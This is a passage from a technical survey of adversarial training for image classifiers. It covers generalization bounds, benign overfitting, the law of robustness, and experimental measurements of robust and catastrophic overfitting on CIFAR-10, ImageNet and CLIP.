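where a increases with the expansiveness of the training attack, and C depends on the slopes of the loss and on the measuring attack. For a fixed number of steps, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. Tian and Mao point out that the 2022 bound lacks this property, as does the one in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024). The price is exponential growth in T. For non-convex losses a is at least 2, so the bracket exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps.

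When standard PGD is used to measure the gap, the bound approaches a constant, at most 2r√d times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, 2r√d is about 3.5, the greatest distance between two altered versions of the same image. Tian and Mao caution that the gap itself may still vanish. The constant appears because PGD is an approximate attack. The exact robust loss is a maximum over perturbations, and its value changes gradually with the weights even when the worst perturbation changes abruptly.

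To test the role of the sign function, they replaced it with tanh(γ·gradient), a smooth function that approaches the sign as γ grows. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of γ gave smaller gaps. Test error climbed late in training with γ = 100,000 but not with γ = 10. However, networks trained with the smoother attacks remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on their training images, so their gaps were small because training had not solved the game.

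Besides smoothness, the experiment also changes the attack's strength. A gradient of 0.001 produces a full step under the sign function but only 1% of a step under tanh with γ = 10, so the smoother attack is weaker. A weaker attack would narrow the gap for reasons other than smoothness. Tian and Mao also tried a family of attacks whose steps have a fixed length, and most of these produced gaps above 30 percentage points. Standard PGD was still the strongest attack in the family, so the results support a role for the sign function but don't separate its effect from that of attack strength.

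Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, took networks from different stages of adversarial training, used each one to perturb the CIFAR-10 images, and trained a new network from scratch on the result. The new network's error on perturbed test images was 3.6% when the perturbations came from the epoch 80 network (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and 27.7% when they came from the epoch 120 network. The perturbed data became harder to generalize from during the same period in which robust overfitting began.

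### Which quantity a bound should control

Stability theory also covers games in which one adversary faces the whole data set, such as GANs. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2021) and *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) prove bounds for games where the adversary's payoff is strongly concave, meaning that it curves down from a single peak at no less than some minimum rate. The adversary's best response then changes gradually as the learner's weights change, so the gradient does not jump. If replacing one example moves each player's strategy by at most s, the gap is at most L·√(κ² + 1)·s in the first paper and L·(1 + κ)·s in the second. The condition number κ grows without limit as the peak flattens. At κ = 10, the bounds are about 10Ls and 11Ls.

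Ozdaglar and colleagues object that the gap is the wrong quantity to bound when the adversary is shared. In their example of such a game, mentioned earlier, the learner picks w between 0 and 1 and the adversary picks one number θ for the whole data set. Each example is a random number z with mean zero and standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the payoff is

½w² − w − wθ²/(2n²) + wzθ.

On the population, z averages zero, so the adversary's best choice is θ = 0 and the learner's is w = 1, for a payoff of −½. On a sample, z averages g/n, where g is roughly standard Gaussian. The adversary then chooses θ = gn, which adds wg²/2 to the payoff, and the learner lowers w to 1 − g²/2, or to 0 if that is negative. The gap is never positive, but the excess averages about 0.135 for large n. More data doesn't help, because the example lets the adversary's range grow with n.

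Ozdaglar and colleagues propose comparing the learner's excess on the population with its excess on the sample. In the notation used here, this is the gap minus (v − v̂). Their bound allows a payoff that is non-convex for the learner and merely concave for the adversary:

2C√(Lℓs) + Ls + 4L′C′/√n.

Here ℓ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, L′ is the steepest slope in the adversary's strategy when the learner plays its best population strategy, and C and C′ measure how large a strategy the adversary needs for its best response on the population and on the sample, respectively. The first two terms bound the gap, and the third covers the difference between the game values. In the example, C′ is proportional to n, so the third term does not shrink and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. In the evasion game, a bound on the gap is enough on its own, as shown earlier.

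Small excess may also be too ambitious a goal, since no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum of a non-convex function. *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) therefore studies whether a point where the training loss is nearly flat is also nearly flat for the population loss, although such a point may still have a high loss. For gradient descent-ascent with a concave adversary, the error contains a term of order n^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 0.1 requires 100 million examples.

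The concave theory does not cover adversarial training of deep networks, because the loss need not be concave in the adversary's perturbation. If a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies it after a small perturbation in either of two opposite directions, the loss is lower at the original image than at both perturbed images, which is impossible for a concave function. Concavity makes the adversary's best response change gradually as the learner changes, which makes it possible to prove that the algorithm is stable. The proof that stability implies a small generalization gap does not need concavity.

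Free adversarial training updates the perturbations and the network together instead of completing the attack before each network update. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds suggesting that this faster method may have a smaller generalization gap.

### A PAC-Bayes account of robust overfitting

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over classifiers, such as the spread of weights that random batches produce during training. Let P be a distribution fixed before seeing the data and Q the distribution after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

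average of R over Q ≤ average of R̂ over Q + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/b + bC²/(8n).

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far training has moved Q away from P. The constant b is chosen in advance, and C is now the largest possible loss. With the best b, the last two terms add up to C·√((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). For 50,000 images and C = 1, keeping this sum below 0.1 at 95% confidence requires a KL divergence below about 1,000. A standard network for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million weights, so the divergence could average only about 0.0001 per weight.

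Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, use this bound to follow a network through training. They take P and Q to be Gaussian and approximate the training robust loss by a quadratic function near a reference point. The bound then consists of:

- the training robust loss at the reference point
- two bias terms, which depend on how far the centre of Q lies from that point
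- the curvature-weighted variance, ½(λ₁σ₁² + λ₂σ₂² + …), where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights in that direction
- the KL terms, which grow with the size of the weights and also when Q becomes very concentrated
- a remainder for the quadratic approximation, and constants

If training has settled into a steady state, with learning rate α and momentum m (the share of the previous step carried into the next), each product in the variance term is

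λσ² = αγ / [(1 − m)·(2 − αλ/(1 + m))],

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. The steady state requires λ to stay below 2(1 + m)/α. At m = 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 for a rate of 0.01.

Xu and Zhang trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Immediately after the first cut, curvature and noise had hardly changed, so the variance term fell roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the KL terms rose only logarithmically. Robust test error dropped at the same time. But the lower learning rate allowed sharper curvature, and by epoch 150 the largest curvatures had risen about fourfold and the noise about twofold. The variance term and robust test error both rose again, while training error kept falling.

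They calculated the variances σᵢ² from the formulas rather than observing them directly. At each epoch, they attacked batches of training images with PGD and used power iteration to estimate up to 20 directions of greatest curvature. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix of second derivatives until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. They then measured how much the gradients of different batches varied along the estimated directions and used the results to calculate σᵢ². They used a separate recursion for the period just after each cut. The curvature estimate holds the perturbation fixed while the weights change, so it leaves out the jumps that cause problems in the stability proofs.

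Curvature matters less in the formula than in their summary. In the product λσ², curvature appears only in the denominator. In the steady state, a fourfold increase in λ from a starting value below the old limit of 38 raises the product by at most half, whereas doubling the noise doubles the product.

Using the variance term to explain overfitting also leaves a logical gap. The term comes from expanding the average training loss over Q, so it does not measure the difference between training and new data. If the average training loss falls while the variance term rises, other parts of the expansion must fall by more than it rises. Xu and Zhang's diagnosis omits the loss at the reference point, the remainder and the constants. Their experiments therefore show a correlation between the variance term and test error, but the theorem does not imply one.

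Comparisons between training methods support the correlation. Under ordinary training, curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second cut, and the variance term continued to decline. Adversarial weight perturbation, which penalizes sharp curvature by also perturbing the weights during training, kept both low and generalized better, but had a higher training loss.

Xu and Zhang estimate only selected terms in a few directions, so they obtain curves to compare with test error but no guaranteed error rate. The stability bounds for deep networks also describe trends, because they depend on worst-case slopes that nobody has shown to be small. Numerical guarantees are possible for penalized linear classifiers, as the MNIST calculation shows. For neural networks, Mustafa and colleagues published PAC-Bayes bounds in 2024 that they call non-vacuous (lower than the trivial bound), but these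 apply to stochastic networks, not to a single network with fixed weights.

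## Theory of networks large enough to fit every training attack

Many networks have enough weights to classify every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, which brings their training robust risk to zero. The general bounds are usually too loose to show how such a network will do on new data. Researchers therefore study data with a simple known structure, where they can work out what the network learns. Some results show that the network stays robust on new data, while others show that it fails. As before, d is the number of inputs, n the number of training examples and r the attack radius.

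### Memorizing a ball around each training example

Zero training robust risk is fairly cheap. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that about n·d weights are enough, ignoring logarithms, if examples with different labels lie more than 4r apart. Their network works as follows:

1. For each training example labelled +1, a small subnetwork computes the squared distance from the input to that example. This takes about d weights because the squared distance is a sum of d terms.
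2. Further layers turn the distance into a bump, which is above ¾ within distance r of the example and below 1/(2n) beyond a somewhat larger distance.
3. The network adds up all the bumps, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 5/2.

Within r of a positive example, the output is at least 4·¾ − 5/2 = ½. Within r of a negative example, the bumps add up to at most ½, so the output is at most −½. The sign is therefore correct throughout the ball of radius r around every training example.

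For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. The resulting network solves the training game exactly, but it outputs −1 everywhere except close to a positive training example. It therefore misclassifies every new positive example that is not close to one in the training set.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, showed how the network size needed to fit every training attack depends on ρ, the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. For n training examples with d input dimensions, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), about √n weights are enough, the same as without an adversary. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about 0.00000007. For larger ρ, some data sets require a first hidden layer with at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) units. At ρ = 0.3 and the size of CIFAR-10, that is 277 units, with about 850,000 weights in the first layer alone.

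### When no network of moderate size is robust on new data

Li and colleagues also proved that robustness on new data can require a number of weights exponential in d, even when a linear classifier makes no errors without an adversary. They place a grid of K^(d−1) points on a flat boundary, with K evenly spaced values for each of the first d − 1 inputs, then move each point slightly to one side and label it by that side.

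Because an adversary can push every point back onto the boundary, a robust classifier must label every grid point there correctly, and the labels may form any pattern. Networks that can produce every pattern have a VC dimension of at least K^(d−1). A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of weights, so the number of weights must grow exponentially with d. A counting argument extends the result to networks that may mislabel a small constant share of the points.

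For networks of moderate size, the training game can have value 0 while the population game has a value well above 0. This difference causes part of the robust generalization gap, and choosing another network of the same size can't remove that part.

A much larger network would not necessarily help either. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels. At a grid point missing from the sample, the adversary can present the point on the boundary, where any learner is wrong half the time. With 21 inputs and K = 5, the grid has about 95 trillion points, so any realistic sample misses almost all of them.

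Images probably have more structure than this grid. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, Li and colleagues' lower bound is exponential in k instead of d. When the classes are 2s apart and r is below s, it is of order

(2s·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

The paper cites evidence that about 10 dimensions can describe MNIST digits. With k = 10, d = 784 and r = 0.1, the formula gives less than one weight, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why robustness is hard to learn on MNIST.

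### Fitting wrong labels and staying robust

In benign overfitting, a network fits its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and still comes close to the lowest possible error on new data. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proved that this can happen when adversarial training is applied to networks with one hidden layer. Each example in their model is μ or −μ plus random noise, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each input. A small share β of the labels is wrong, and the adversary may move an example by a Euclidean distance of up to r. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main conditions are:

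- d is at least n² and at least n‖μ‖²
- r is at most ‖μ‖, for the training robust loss to reach zero
- r is at most ‖μ‖²√(n/d), for robustness on new data

If the signal is also strong enough, the robust error on new data is close to β, which no classifier can beat.

A linear example shows how a classifier can fit wrong labels harmlessly. Suppose the sample has 100 examples, 10 of them with wrong labels, with 20,000 inputs each and ‖μ‖ = 10. If the weights are the sum of y·x over the sample, which resembles the first training step in the model of Wang and colleagues, they equal 80μ plus the noise of all 100 examples.

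For a wrongly labelled training example, the signal lowers the given label's score by about 8,000. But the weights also contain that example's noise, which raises the score by about 20,000, so the classifier fits the wrong label by a margin of about 12,000. The weights contain none of a new example's noise, and the signal favours its correct label by about 8,000. The weights have length 1,625, so an attack of radius r lowers any score by 1,625r.

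| Attack radius | Score left on a wrongly labelled training example | Score left on a correctly labelled new example | Robust error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,375 | 6,375 | 10% |
| 5 | 3,875 | −125 | about 58% |

The scores are averages, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. At r = 1, the classifier fits all 100 training examples robustly, and the 10-point gap comes entirely from label noise. At r = 5, it still usually fits all 100, so it solves the training game, but its robust error is about 48 points above the 10% that a classifier using only the direction of μ would have. Once r reaches ‖μ‖, the adversary can make the two classes identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.

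Wang and colleagues see no conflict between their guarantee and robust overfitting, because the guarantee covers only limited attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was milder at an attack radius of 2/255 than at larger radii, which fits this explanation.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the theory to a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. One patch carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ and the others contain only noise. Let S be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch. The theorem covers two ranges of attack:

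- If r is at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the network's width, it is enough for n·S² to exceed a constant. The network then learns to attend to the signal.
- If r is larger but still at most a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, n·S² must be of order 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss. Attention stays almost uniform, and the network behaves like a linear model.

In both ranges, the robust error on new images is at most exp(−C·d·S²·(1 − r/‖μ‖)²), where C is a constant and d is the number of inputs per patch. Once r reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

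This is a weaker form of benign overfitting, because the model has no wrong labels to fit. Together, the theorem's conditions require d to be at least of order n⁴/ε⁴, which is over 20 trillion for 22 images and a target loss of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiments used at most 22 training images with 1,024 inputs per patch. Accuracy depended on n·S² much as the theorem predicts, but the theorem can't explain this result because the experiments were so far outside its conditions.

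### When fitting the sample does harm

Wrong labels do more damage when examples lie close together. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) considered data concentrated in small balls of radius s, each containing a single class. With enough data, every ball contains at least one wrongly labelled training example. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that example, so an adversary can make it misclassify any new input from the ball by moving the input at most 2s. With 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training examples are enough, with 95% probability, to make every such classifier vulnerable on all new data.

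The theorem assumes only that the classifier fits the unperturbed examples. If training also uses a radius of 2s, the adversary can move correctly labelled training examples onto the wrongly labelled one. No classifier can give that point both labels, so the training robust risk cannot reach zero. The training game therefore penalizes this kind of memorization if the training radius is large enough.

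Sanyal and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 15% of the labels randomized. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training examples, of which 994 had randomized labels. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training avoids memorizing some label noise, though the network still fitted most of the 9,000 randomized labels (15% of 60,000). *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, a 2022 follow-up, strengthened the theorem and found that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

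Overfitting can also do harm when all the labels are correct. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies a network that cannot represent the robust feature of a few training examples. The network fits these examples by memorizing noise in the patches that don't carry the signal, and this noise eventually overwhelms the signal learned from the other examples. Robust error is then almost zero on the training data but approaches one half on new data. The training adversary can alter only the patch that carries the signal, so training never penalizes the network for relying on noise elsewhere.

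The theorem allows at most about log d hard examples, which is about eight for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. In Lee and Chung's image experiments, 60 robustly trained copies of a standard network all misclassified the same 5,217 training images, even at their best stage of training. Hard examples are therefore far more common in practice than the theorem assumes.

### The law of robustness

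Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the output at an example is +1, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can make it negative. Suppose that a model with p parameters has a squared training error below the noise level by some fixed amount. Then, ignoring logarithms, L must be at least of order

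√(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit the data, but a fit with constant L needs about n·d. The argument is simplest for a perfect fit to random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. It cannot often equal both +1 and −1, so at least one of these values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
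2. Both labels occur about n/2 times in the sample. The chance that this function fits all of them is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e^p different functions. One of them is likely to fit the sample only if p is at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law is nearly tight using a sum of bumps around the training examples, with n(d + 1) parameters. This is essentially the memorizing network described earlier. It outputs zero away from the training data, so a perfect and smooth fit can still be useless on new examples.

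For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, so their law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law also applies only to models that fit below the noise level, so stopping training before that point avoids the requirement.

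*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later removed the assumption of isoperimetry, but one of the resulting bounds on L grows only like n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) recovered the original rate for data with heavier tails, provided that a measure of the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. A model with n·d parameters violates this condition when d is large. The bound on L then weakens to about n√d/p, so a smooth fit might need only n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter showed that the weakening is real for some distributions when the model is large enough.

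Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust generalization a "fantastic open problem". The 2026 paper *Does Order Matter* addresses part of it. Besides the bound for perfect fits given earlier, it covers any predictor whose squared training error is at least ε below the noise variance σ². The robust generalization gap is then at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)².

With σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.09 and Lr = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0475. A smaller L raises this bound because it limits how much the attack can add to the training loss. As with perfect fits, the bound reflects only noise that affects every predictor.

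The paper also turns the gap into a lower bound on L. For the whole class of smooth functions, the bound again grows like n^(1/d). For functions with low robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius and is informative only when n^(−1/d) is small compared with ε. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that would require about 10 trillion examples even if the unknown constant were 1. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the paper does not establish how large a network must be to generalize robustly.

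### Which assumptions fit images and malware

The guarantees of benign overfitting require far more input features (d) than training examples (n). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the condition d ≥ n² requires 2.5 billion features, but each image has only 3,072. Wang and colleagues suggest medical data as a better match, since a study may have few patients but many measurements for each. A malware vendor with 100,000 files would need about 10 billion features. Spherical perturbations are also a poor model of the changes a malware author can make.

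The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues assumes that new examples lie within the attacker's reach of wrongly labelled training examples. They found visible label errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Li and colleagues cite measurements showing that images with different labels usually lie much further apart than the attack radius, so few new images are close enough to a mislabelled one. Malware may fit the theorem better because files from the same family are often near-copies, so many new variants could be within an evader's reach of a single file wrongly labelled harmless.

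## Experiments measuring robust overfitting

Besides analyzing their Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on two image datasets. On MNIST, robust test error stayed close to robust training error, and the network reached about 90% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they trained the wide residual network (a standard image classifier) described earlier. It withstood almost every PGD attack on its training images but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, even though its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%.

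Those figures describe the end of training. Checking whether the network had been better earlier required attacking the test images after every epoch, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) did in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

### Robust error over the course of training

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. PGD started from a random perturbation and took 10 steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

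Shortly after the first drop, robust test error reached a low of 43.2%. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. The final network therefore misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 test images under attack than the network at the low point. Ordinary test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an engineer who looked only at unperturbed test images would have preferred the less robust network.

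Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on three more data sets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They also tried ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

| Data set | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
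| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training public networks instead of starting from scratch, and the final ℓ∞ error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. The paper also gives three different radii for the ℓ2 attack on ImageNet.

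The lowest of 200 measurements is partly luck, but the rise in robust error on CIFAR-10 is too large for luck to explain. For 200 saved versions (checkpoints) of a network and 10,000 test images, the finite-class formula from earlier gives α = 2.1 points at 95% confidence. Even if the measured error was too low by that much for the best checkpoint and too high by the same amount for the final one, robust error on the population would still have risen by about 4 points. The final network therefore had an excess robust risk of at least that size, as measured by this attack. The 1.2-point rise on SVHN is too small for this argument to rule out luck.

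### Learning rates, network size and regularization

Robust overfitting also occurs without a sudden cut in the learning rate, even though the sudden improvement after the cut suggests that the schedule might cause it. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on a smaller network, ResNet-18: many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cycle that raises the rate and then lowers it. The error curves became smoother but still turned upwards, and none reached as low an error as the sudden cut did. Tuning the sudden cut improved the lowest error only from 46.7% to 46.0%. On SVHN, where training began at a lower rate, robust error started rising before any cut.

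Larger networks and longer training both make it easier to fit the sample, but in experiments by Rice and colleagues, a larger network reduced robust error on new data while longer training increased it. Doubling the width of the network in their main experiment lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, though the wider network's error still rose 7 points after its best checkpoint. When they varied the width, robust error followed double descent, a pattern in ordinary training where test error often falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

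They also tested standard remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18, choosing the best setting for each. Two of these penalize large weights. Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
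| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

For early stopping, the last column gives the error of the checkpoint chosen on the held-out images. The paper's appendix lists a final error of 51.4% with the ℓ2 penalty, but the 8.8-point rise printed beside it would match a final error of 55.2%.

No remedy trained to the end matched early stopping. With the ℓ2 penalty, cutout or mixup, the lowest error reached during training differed from that of early stopping alone by no more than the sampling error of 10,000 images, so combining these remedies with early stopping gained little or nothing. Very strong weight penalties stopped robust overfitting, but training and test error then coincided at a higher level than early stopping achieved, so the gap was small but the excess was large. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping,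 clearly reduced the error, to 40.2%.

### Early stopping and the newer methods

Robust overfitting also distorted earlier comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalizes a network when its predictions change under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, almost ten points lower than the 53% of the network trained by Schmidt and colleagues. Most of this apparent advantage came from when training stopped. The public TRADES code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack as in the original TRADES evaluation.

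A stronger test supports this conclusion. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack and counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 53.4% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, 53.1% for TRADES, and 44.0% for an older network from standard adversarial training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the early-stopped network appears to be the double-width version, judging by its originally reported accuracy, and its size probably helped.

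Choosing the checkpoint on the test images makes the reported error too optimistic, because the choice uses information about those images. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test images.

This procedure also makes the simplest uniform convergence theorem applicable again. The held-out images play no part in fitting the weights, so the 200 checkpoints are a finite class of fixed classifiers. With 1,000 held-out images, α is 6.7 points, and the chosen checkpoint is within 13.4 points of the best of the 200 at 95% confidence. The observed loss was only 0.2 points. The guarantee covers only checkpoints from that run, so it doesn't rule out a far better network elsewhere in the full class of networks.

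### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with PGD is slow because PGD takes many steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead, but training with it can end in catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to 0% within a few epochs, while robustness against FGSM rises rapidly.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and in a repeat run with frequent checkpoints, the drop took about 75 batches. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80% over roughly the same period. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within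 7.5% of its level, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. Minimizing the training loss would therefore do almost nothing to undo the change. Even three-step PGD failed to reveal the collapse, giving a robust accuracy of 86%.

In the game, the learner exploits a weakness in the training adversary. After the collapse, FGSM greatly underestimates the robust risk on the training set. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because in robust overfitting the network becomes increasingly resistant to the same attack on those images. FGSM training can produce robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. With a step of 7/255, which was small enough to prevent the collapse, robust error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

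Remedies for catastrophic overfitting mostly alter the attack, for instance by adding random noise or adapting the step size. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. On CIFAR-10, Pan's base method collapsed in half of its runs without this rule and in none with it. Starting from a pretrained network may also help. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a network trained from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256 photographs ended with almost no robustness to PGD at a radius of 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). Fine-tuning small modules added to a pretrained network remained stable at radii below 16.

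### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Robust overfitting still appears in recent experiments with standard adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs was most robust at epoch 108, and the later decline was milder at a small attack radius. The CIFAR-10 results of Rice and colleagues fit this trend. Error rose by 8.2 points with their ℓ∞ attack, which could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, and by 2.7 points with their ℓ2 attack, which could move it by only 0.5. On CIFAR-100, however, the two attacks produced almost equal rises, so perturbation size is not the only factor.

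Lee and Chung measured the robust generalization gap separately from the decline after the best checkpoint. They used adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher. They averaged over five distillation methods and compared two teachers that differed in their confidence on the hardest training images:

| Teacher on the hardest images | Fall in robust test accuracy after the peak | Final robust generalization gap |
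|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7.2 points | 53.2 points |
| Uncertain | 0.5 points | 28.1 points |

The uncertain teacher nearly eliminated robust overfitting but left a 28-point gap. It is unknown how much of that gap is excess robust risk.

Gaps are often smaller in current comparisons. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight methods and found gaps of 3 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 20 on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 training ran for 100 epochs with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 80, leaving 20 epochs for robust overfitting to develop, compared with 100 in the main experiment of Rice and colleagues. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what is effectively early stopping.

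The gap is a poor way to rank networks, although Luo and colleagues treat a smaller one as a sign of better robust generalization. In their CIFAR-10 results, VGG-16, an older architecture, had gaps of only 1 to 5 points, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44% to 47%. The wide residual networks, which had larger gaps, reached 51% to 55%.

Vision-language models add a different problem, because adversarial tuning can make them more robust on the classes used in training but apparently less robust on new ones. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. Adversarial prompt tuning leaves most of the model unchanged and trains only a few vectors that replace part of the description. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts on some of the classes in each of 11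 data sets and tested them on the others. With a standard tuning method, robust accuracy averaged 27.4% on the classes seen in training and 11.0% on new classes. A robust version of CLIP without prompt tuning scored 14.6% and 16.1%.

Chen and colleagues plot training curves in which robust loss stays stable on new images of the seen classes but climbs on new classes. They therefore distinguish this from robust overfitting. The new classes come from a different distribution than the training data, as a new malware family would, so testing on held-out images of the seen classes would not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues' own method raised robust accuracy on new classes to 15.7% without lowering it on seen classes.

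### How close training comes to an equilibrium

At every network width that Rice and colleagues tried, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final network. Judging by PGD attacks, the final network was closer to the equilibrium of the training game and further from that of the population game. Early stopping works by halting the learner before it has solved the training game. Another algorithm might still find a network that fits the sample equally well and does better on new data, so these results don't show that every solution of the training game is poor.

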